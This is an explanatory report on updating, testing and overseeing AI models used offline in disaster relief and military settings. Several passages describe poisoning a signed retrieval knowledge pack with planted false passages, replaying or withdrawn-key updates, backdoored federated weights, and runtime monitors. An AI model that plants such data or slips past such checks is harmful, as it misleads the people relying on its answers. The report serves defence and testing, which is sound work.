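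If the photographs come to 3 gigabytes and the team has a steady link of 1 megabit per second, sending them takes 6.7 hours. Labelling them at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. An image model with 86 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 172 megabytes and takes 23 minutes to send back, while a LoRA adapter with 149,000 parameters takes about 2 seconds.

If the same link works for only ten minutes a day, it can carry 75 megabytes a day. Sending the photographs then takes 40 days, while receiving the full model takes three. Sending data out is by far the slowest step, so a faster training computer would hardly help. The team could instead send 100 well-chosen photographs in four days.

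*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), an October study from the software company securagen.ai, proposes a scale from C0 to C4 for such situations. C0 and C1 can have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs, so the scale does not measure signal strength alone. The levels and update channels below come from the study, but the slowest steps are estimates because the study did not time collection, labelling or retraining.

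| Level | Connection | How updates arrive | Likely slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Constant, with the model wholly or partly in the cloud | Continuously, from the provider | Labelling and testing |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but the model runs locally | Frequent synchronisation | Labelling and testing |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | In scheduled windows | Waiting for a window, or sending data through it |
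| C3, disconnected | No routine two-way link | Signed files on approved media or one-way links | Getting data out and files approved |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | People carry media in under controlled procedures | Carrying and inspecting the media |

At C3, a one-way link into the site may deliver updates without letting any field data out. The developers would then have to retrain on data from elsewhere, which may not resemble the site's data. At C4, it can be quicker to bring the labellers and a training computer inside than to get approval for every transfer.

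A service built on a language model can be updated without replacing the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a local collection of documents and gives the model the passages most relevant to each question. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis package such documents with their search index as a "knowledge pack". A new pack could give an assistant the information that local engineers count cracks above doorways as damage. It could not enable an image model to recognise cracked adobe, because a pack adds information without improving the model's skills.

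In tests of packs on a Raspberry Pi 5 with no network access, converting 950 passages into searchable form took 28.8 minutes. Checking a finished pack's signature and files took 4.4 milliseconds, and loading it took 2.7 seconds. Building packs elsewhere therefore makes sense, but building one on site is still possible. At the same speed, 10,000 passages would take about five hours, which a team could run overnight.

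The experiment also suggests that a team could use a log of declined questions to choose what to request in the next pack. The software declined to answer if no passage was similar enough to the question. On average, it declined 88% of questions about subjects missing from the pack, but only 28% of the unanswerable questions about subjects the pack covered. The log would therefore be useful for finding missing subjects, but would miss most of the gaps within subjects already covered.

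The US Navy's Project AMMO addressed the whole update cycle for software that helps underwater drones recognise mines. Updating a model reportedly took six months before the project and days afterwards. A 2026 contract for mine detection is worth up to $99.7 million.

A shorter update loop can be very valuable. If a model loses one percentage point of accuracy each week and an update restores all of it, replacing the model every 26 weeks leaves it 13 points below its best on average. Weekly replacement reduces that to half a point. But this assumes that each update works, and retraining on badly labelled sonar images would make the model worse, however quickly the update arrived. The change from months to days doesn't measure how many more mines the updated models find or how many false alarms they raise.

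### Learning across several sites

Federated learning lets several sites train one model without sending their raw data anywhere. A coordinator sends every site the current model, each site trains it on local examples, and the sites send back their changed weights. The coordinator averages these, usually giving larger datasets more influence:

w(new) = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where wₖ are the weights from site k, nₖ is its number of examples and n is the total. Then the next round begins. If three relief teams have 40, 60 and 100 labelled photographs, their models count for 20%, 30% and 50% of the average.

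The number of rounds is often a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. If a team has contact once a week, training that needs 100 rounds will take almost two years, even if each update is a tiny LoRA adapter. The coordinator can continue without a team that misses a round, but the model then learns less from that team's location. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider this kind of learning natural at C1 and C2, marginal at C3 and impractical at C4. A site that can only receive files cannot contribute.

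Federated learning also requires local labels, and it can combine sites that should stay separate. No single model can be right about the cracked façades in both the plaster town and the masonry town, however many rounds of training the teams complete.

Keeping raw data on site only partly protects privacy, because the returned weights can reveal some of the data a site trained on. A dishonest participant can also send weights that plant a hidden fault in the shared model. Changed weights are much harder for a person to inspect than a folder of documents.

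### Checking and undoing updates

A disconnected device must be able to reject false updates without contacting the developers. The publisher calculates a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key and checks the files against the hashes. If both checks pass, the files came from someone with the secret key and have not changed since.

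Signature and hash checks do not show that an update is current or suitable. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried nine invalid packs on the Raspberry Pi. The checks rejected the three with altered files, mismatched files or an unknown signer, but accepted the other six: an older pack, a repeat of the current one, an expired one, one built for different search software, and two signed with a key that the publisher had withdrawn.

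They then added checks for the version number, expiry date, compatibility and withdrawn keys. The stricter procedure rejected all nine packs and took about the same time. Their first version mistakenly accepted a pack signed with the withdrawn key if the pack listed the current key, because the software checked the listed key and the signature separately. They found this during review and repeated the tests.

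Expiry dates work only if the device's clock is right, which is hard to ensure after months without contact. Without a trusted clock, a device can reject any update older than the one installed, but it cannot detect whether someone is withholding newer ones.

Refusing old versions, which stops an attacker from reinstalling one to bring back a known weakness, also makes it harder to undo a bad update. The relief team might want the same old version because the new one misses collapsed roofs. If version numbers must always rise, the publisher would have to sign the old version again under a new number, and for a disconnected team that could take as long as the original update. The device could instead keep the last approved version and let an authorised person switch back to it, with a record of who did so and why.

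Changes made on the device are easier to undo if the team planned for it. Tent alters less than 1% of the model's parameters, so a copy of their original values takes little space. A team can delete a faulty capsule as easily as a LoRA adapter. But adaptation from live inputs has no signature to check, so anyone who can stage scenes in front of the camera can influence how the model adapts.

An update can have a valid signature and still contain false information. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that their model had answered correctly and wrote five short passages supporting a wrong answer to each. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the new pack with the proper key, and it passed every check. The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

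Checks on the answers hardly helped. The false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so the search software rated them highly relevant. Other software tested whether the retrieved passages supported each answer, and 13 of the 14 planted answers passed because the false passages did support them. The attack was fairly crude, since about one passage in seven was false, and a careful editor might have noticed it, but only by reading the pack before anyone signed it.

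The team can also keep a list of questions with known answers and test the model on them after each update. This would catch widespread damage but could easily miss a targeted attack. If an attacker has corrupted the answers to 30 out of 1,000 likely questions, a random sample of 20 questions has only about a 46% chance of including any of them.

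## What can operators do when accuracy cannot be promised?

Operators can estimate a rough minimum accuracy when they arrive, check answers where a mistake would be worse than the effort of checking, and avoid using the service for decisions that no practical test could justify. Most of this takes simple arithmetic and inspecting a few dozen buildings. The developers have to do some of the work before the team leaves, because only they have the archive and the time to test the model in conditions it was not trained for.

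### Is AI really brittle?

Engineers often call AI brittle, meaning that it works well within certain limits and fails outside them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that testers cannot safely assume either part of this description.

Even within its limits, a model that counts as excellent may be far less reliable than safety engineers expect. Standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment set levels that correspond roughly to tolerable failure rates. Showing by testing alone that a service meets one of these rates takes a long run without failures. If a service makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The failure rates below come from Lohn, and the last column applies this rule:

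| Safety level | Failures tolerated | Flawless testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial standard, lowest | 1 in 10 uses | 29 uses |
| Industrial standard, highest | 1 in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 uses |
| Aviation, low-risk software | 1 in 1,000 hours | About 3,000 hours (four months) |
| Aviation, most critical software | 1 in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

The earthquake model's error rate of 8% in the archive just meets the lowest industrial level, but its error rate of 35% in the masonry town does not. Continuous use requires much higher accuracy. Lohn calculates that software processing ten images a second would need to be 99.999997% accurate to meet even aviation's low-risk level.

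This comparison is rough, as Lohn acknowledges. Some standards do not assign software a failure probability, and a wrong label is not always a dangerous failure. The levels also apply to whole systems, which can be more reliable than their parts. If the model misses 20% of damaged buildings and a separate inspection misses 10%, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 2%. If the inspector and the model misjudge cracks in the same way, they could together miss as many as 10%.

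Lohn found that accuracy often fell gradually outside the limits. He degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked areas, each at ten strengths, and ran five image networks on them without retraining. Accuracy fell at different rates for different networks. Two stayed relatively accurate when brightness changed, and two others when noise was added. All five were less accurate when many small patches hid part of the image than when one large patch hid about the same area, so falling ash might be a bigger problem than a parked van that blocks as much of the view.

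These tests changed only image quality, which can worsen gradually. A change from brick to adobe has no comparable scale, and the steep losses in the BRIGHT Challenge came partly from moving to new disasters. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also warns that machine-learning systems often do not degrade smoothly at the edge of a well-defined region.

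Both accounts can be right, because Lohn measured averages over many photographs. Suppose that, in every 100 photographs, a little more blur makes the model wrong about 10 it used to get right, and right about 3 it used to get wrong. Average accuracy falls by only seven points, but the people in those 10 buildings now get a wrong answer instead of a right one.

### Writing an operating envelope

An aircraft's operating envelope might specify altitudes, speeds and permitted weather. Physics helps engineers predict which conditions are dangerous, such as flying near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense, most machine-learning models have no equivalent theory, and their failures can be scattered throughout the range of normal conditions.

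Its guidebook therefore describes exhaustive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components and recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To measure the average, testers can run the model across a planned range of conditions. To find the worst case, they search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. For example, if the earthquake model misses a collapsed porch in shadow, they would try other porches and other shadows.

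The developers should also hold out whole disasters and degrade the test photographs step by step, noting where accuracy drops below the level that users need. They can then write an envelope in terms that someone in the field can check. An invented one for the earthquake model might read:

| Condition | Tested range | What to do outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Building material | Timber and brick | Inspect by hand |
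| Light | Daylight, no snow | Wait, or inspect by hand |
| Picture quality | At least 1,000 pixels across, no visible blur | Take another photograph |
| Model version | The version tested | Repeat the acceptance test |

The envelope should list the rates of missed damage and false alarms separately. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-weapon detector whose developers are rewarded for catching attacks. They then penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. The guidebook also recommends that developers supply a "data card", which describes where the training data came from and how they were processed, and a "model card", which lists the model's intended uses and known weaknesses. A team that will work offline should take copies of both cards.

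A successful demonstration does not remove the need to define a system's operating envelope. The US government rates the maturity of new technology on a nine-level scale. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that an AI system can reach level seven, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose also assessing the data, the evidence from testing, the system's goals, its oversight and the readiness of its users.

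A service can still fail under conditions inside its envelope. The masonry town falls within the envelope above because it has brick buildings, daylight and sharp photographs, so the team has to find the problem with the cracked façades after arriving there.

### An acceptance test on arrival

The simplest local test requires an unbroken run of correct answers. If a model's accuracy is a, the chance that it gets n random cases right in a row is aⁿ. To support an accuracy of a with 95% confidence, the team needs a run long enough that aⁿ is at most 0.05:

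| Correct answers in a row | Accuracy supported | Chance that a 92% accurate model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 80% | 31% |
| 29 | 90% | 9% |
| 299 | 99% | Almost none |

The 14-building test would very probably expose the problem in the masonry town, where the model has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing. But it would also reject the model more than two-thirds of the time in the plaster town, where accuracy is 92%. A larger test that allows some errors is less likely to reject a good model. For example, passing a 40-building test with up to three errors also supports at least 80% accuracy with 95% confidence, and a model with 92% accuracy has a 60% chance of passing.

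The result depends on how the team chooses the buildings:

1. List every building on which the team plans to use the service, for example from a map.
2. Fix the number of buildings and the number of errors allowed, then pick the buildings with random numbers.
3. Have a qualified person inspect each one and record the answer without seeing the model's.
4. Run the model and count its errors.

If the team cannot reach some of the chosen buildings, it should count them as errors or claim the result only for the buildings it can reach. Replacing them with buildings that are easier to reach would bias the test. The team also must not keep drawing new samples until the model passes. A model with exactly 80% accuracy has a 4.4% chance of passing the 14-building test on one attempt, but a 20% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The team must also test on buildings it did not use for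 retraining.

A model can pass the test without being able to find damage. If only 5% of buildings are damaged, a program that labels everything "undamaged" has a 49% chance of getting 14 in a row right. To support a claim that the model detects 80% of damaged buildings, the team needs to test it on 14 damaged ones, which would take about 280 random inspections in that town. Where 70% of buildings are damaged, it would take about 20 inspections.

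The test result no longer applies once the population or the model changes. Operators should test again after an aftershock, a move to another district, a new camera, a model update or any adaptation on the device. The National Academies note that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data, and that slow shifts are hard to detect.

Continued checking helps detect slow shifts. Suppose the team inspects five random buildings a day, or 35 a week, and investigates whenever the model gets seven or more wrong in a week. At 92% accuracy, this would happen by chance in about 2% of weeks. If accuracy had fallen to 80%, it would happen in 57% of weeks, so the team would probably notice within a week or two.

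### When is an answer worth checking?

Operators can compare expected losses to decide whether to use a model unchecked, just as they do to decide when it should abstain. If a check takes 10 minutes and an undetected error wastes 120, skipping checks saves time on average only if accuracy is above 1 − 10/120, or about 92%. At the archive figure of exactly 92%, the expected loss is 9.6 minutes per answer, so using the model unchecked would barely be justified.

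The team's estimate is lower. The local engineer thought there was an 80% chance that this was the plaster town, which gave an expected accuracy of 86.6%. At that accuracy, the team would lose about 16 minutes on average for each unchecked answer, so checking is worthwhile. If the team relied instead on a sample of 40 that put accuracy between 60% and 86%, it would still check, because the whole range is below 92%. More labels would narrow the range but would be unlikely to change the decision.

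Checking all 1,000 photographs would take 167 hours, which the engineer may not have, so the cracked façades should come first. Given the engineer's doubts about the town, the model has a 23% chance of being wrong about each one. Leaving one unchecked therefore loses about 28 minutes on average, compared with about 11 minutes for each of the other photographs.

Inspecting a dozen cracked façades would take two hours and is enough to tell the two towns apart. In the plaster town, the team could then leave the remaining cracked façades unchecked and lose an expected 6 minutes on each, instead of spending 10 on a check. In the masonry town, it could do the same after setting the service to reverse its label for cracked façades. Over 300 façades, this saves about 20 hours in either town, minus the two hours of inspection.

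The rule also ties the number of correct answers needed to how serious an error would be. A run of 14 correct answers supports unchecked use only if an error would be less of a burden than five checks. For 29 correct answers the limit is 10 checks, and for 299 it is 100. If an error would be as much of a burden as 1,000 checks, the team would need 2,995 correct answers in a row.

The team should usually not let the service make life-and-death decisions. It might use the service to choose which buildings engineers visit first, since a later visit can correct a mistake, but it should not use the service to declare a building safe to enter. In the town described earlier, where 70% of buildings are damaged, the model's overall accuracy is 84.5%, but a third of the buildings it labels "undamaged" are damaged.

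### Do people catch the model's mistakes?

The checking rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If people catch only half of the errors they review, each check prevents half as much loss, and checking is worthwhile only when accuracy is below about 83%.

Browne and Bailey write that people using military automation have both trusted it blindly and rejected its good advice, depending on how the advice was presented and what feedback they got. Browne and Bailey do not measure how often either happens. The road-damage model used after the 2024 hurricanes is a more specific warning, because practitioners seldom checked the roads it marked as clear.

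Speed makes careful review harder. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At ten minutes per review, seven people working around the clock could have checked them all, so the number of targets does not prove that reviewers simply deferred to the software. Kane and Chaudhry argue that such models encourage deference because they write fluently and give precise coordinates.

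Human approval also does not guarantee that someone will notice bad data. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken US strike on a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The article does not establish that AI chose the school. But the Pentagon told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, nobody involved caught the mistake in time.

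General lessons about AI may not help operators much. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) studied a US Navy robotics course with 13 trainees in each of two rounds. Scores on general AI-knowledge tests did not reflect the effects of training or broadly predict performance on practical tasks. A questionnaire about realistic naval scenarios better predicted performance on some of those tasks. The study was small and did not measure over-reliance, but it gives some reason to train operators on the actual errors of the model they will use.

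A team can test how often its reviewers catch errors. It could add 20 deliberately mislabelled photographs to the engineer's queue and count how many the engineer corrects. If the engineer corrects 10, the true catch rate is probably between 30% and 70%, which shows that review alone is not a reliable safeguard. The engineer could also record a judgement before seeing the model's answer. This prevents the engineer from deferring to the model, but loses any time the model would have saved.

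### Fallbacks and records

A service also needs a fallback for inputs it cannot handle. The Department of Defense describes an arrangement called runtime assurance, which pairs a model that performs well on average with a simpler, more dependable one. A monitor switches between them for each input. It might check whether the input is outside the range of the training data, or whether altering it slightly would change the answer. On the relief team's laptop, the monitor could crop each photograph slightly, run the model again, and send the photograph to the engineer if the label changes.

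The monitor can fail too, and switching adds its own problems. The guidebook advises testers to verify that the monitor recognises untrustworthy outputs in time, that the switch works in both directions, and that the fallback works adequately. If the fallback is a person, testers should also consider that person's attention, fatigue and response time. An engineer who needs ten minutes per photograph can handle six an hour, so the fallback fails if the service suddenly passes on 60 an hour.

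The National Academies recommend making a model fail on purpose to test whether its monitor detects the failure. They suggest this mainly with deliberate attacks in mind, but a relief team could do something similar by smearing the lens or showing the service a building type missing from the archive.

Some systems have no safe fallback. Lohn gives the example of a car without a steering wheel, which cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. A drone with no radio link may have a similar problem. For such systems, a warning of unfamiliar data is of limited use, and the developers have to measure how well the model performs on that data.

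Records let the team correct earlier mistakes. For each answer, the service should store the input, time, model version, output and confidence, along with whether anyone checked the answer and what they decided. If the team learns on day ten that cracked façades are dangerous here, it can find every building the service wrongly cleared. The log should also mark which checks were random. Otherwise, someone may later calculate the service's overall accuracy from only the doubtful cases it referred for review.

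### What official rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main rule for US weapons. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version intended for a substantially different operating environment needs a new review at both stages. A move from desert to jungle could plausibly qualify. The military services must also monitor whether changes in the environment require more testing.

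A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its operator's intended limits must stop or ask for further input. If it has lost contact with the operator, it can only stop. According to the Department of Defense's test guidebook, the review before fielding also requires a demonstration that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This could be hard to show for a device that gets updates only every few months.

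The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to a damage-mapping drone. It also exempts some weapons from senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs other weapons.

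The 2023 text may not be the latest, so operators should check for a newer version before relying on the requirements above. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the most recent update in March 2026, but on June 5 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that.

Congress may also put some requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard already in the directive. According to NOTUS, the bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

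The United Kingdom's military rule, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with NATO's principle of appropriate judgment and care and with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states endorsed in September 2025. These phrases concern who is responsible for a decision. Meeting them does not show how accurate the software is, because even an attentive officer may be supervising a system whose accuracy in local conditions nobody has measured.

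The closest civilian equivalent is probably the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its high-risk category includes AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, so it could cover some disaster tools. Once the relevant provisions take effect, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Article 26 will require organisations using these systems to follow the instructions and monitor how the systems work. A relief team that uses a service outside its stated operating conditions could therefore face legal as well as technical problems.

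### Field it now or test it first?

US policy moved towards faster AI adoption in 2026. The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released in January, created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and called for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. NSPM-11 made safe and reliable AI one of its four pillars, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it assigned no office or funding to this work.

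Supporters of faster fielding argue that waiting has drawbacks too. CSIS writes that Russia already uses fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement, and that the United States cannot match this pace by deliberating. It also argues that software stays suited to how units fight only if those units use it for a long time. The theory of distribution shift supports part of this argument, because testing on old data cannot show what the right answers are in a new place. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. Similarly, a model that goes through a long approval process could end up certified for conditions that no longer exist.

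Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but also want more capacity to evaluate models. They argue that rushing an evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then stop using it. Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions, which costs money and delays deployment, but consider this worthwhile because failure in combat can have such serious consequences.

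The two sides are closer than they first appear. CSIS wants the experiments to start in American training exercises, with systematic evaluation after each mission, and does not propose learning mainly from mistakes in combat. Kane and Chaudhry also want wide adoption. The two sides differ more clearly over how much evidence people need before they depend on a model.

Correcting a service in use works only if someone discovers its errors, the errors are tolerable in the meantime, and a fix can reach the device. A relief team that uses a model to plan its inspections can meet all three conditions, so it has good reason to start using it early. The case for testing first is much stronger for a disconnected weapon, because people may never learn that it hit the wrong vehicle, the harm is permanent, and an update may be weeks away.

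A 30-day deadline may leave enough time for testing. Running 299 cases could take less than a day, but collecting that many with reliable answers, from conditions like those in the field, could take months. A unit that has kept good records from an earlier model may already have such cases, and could use them to test each new release before relying on it.
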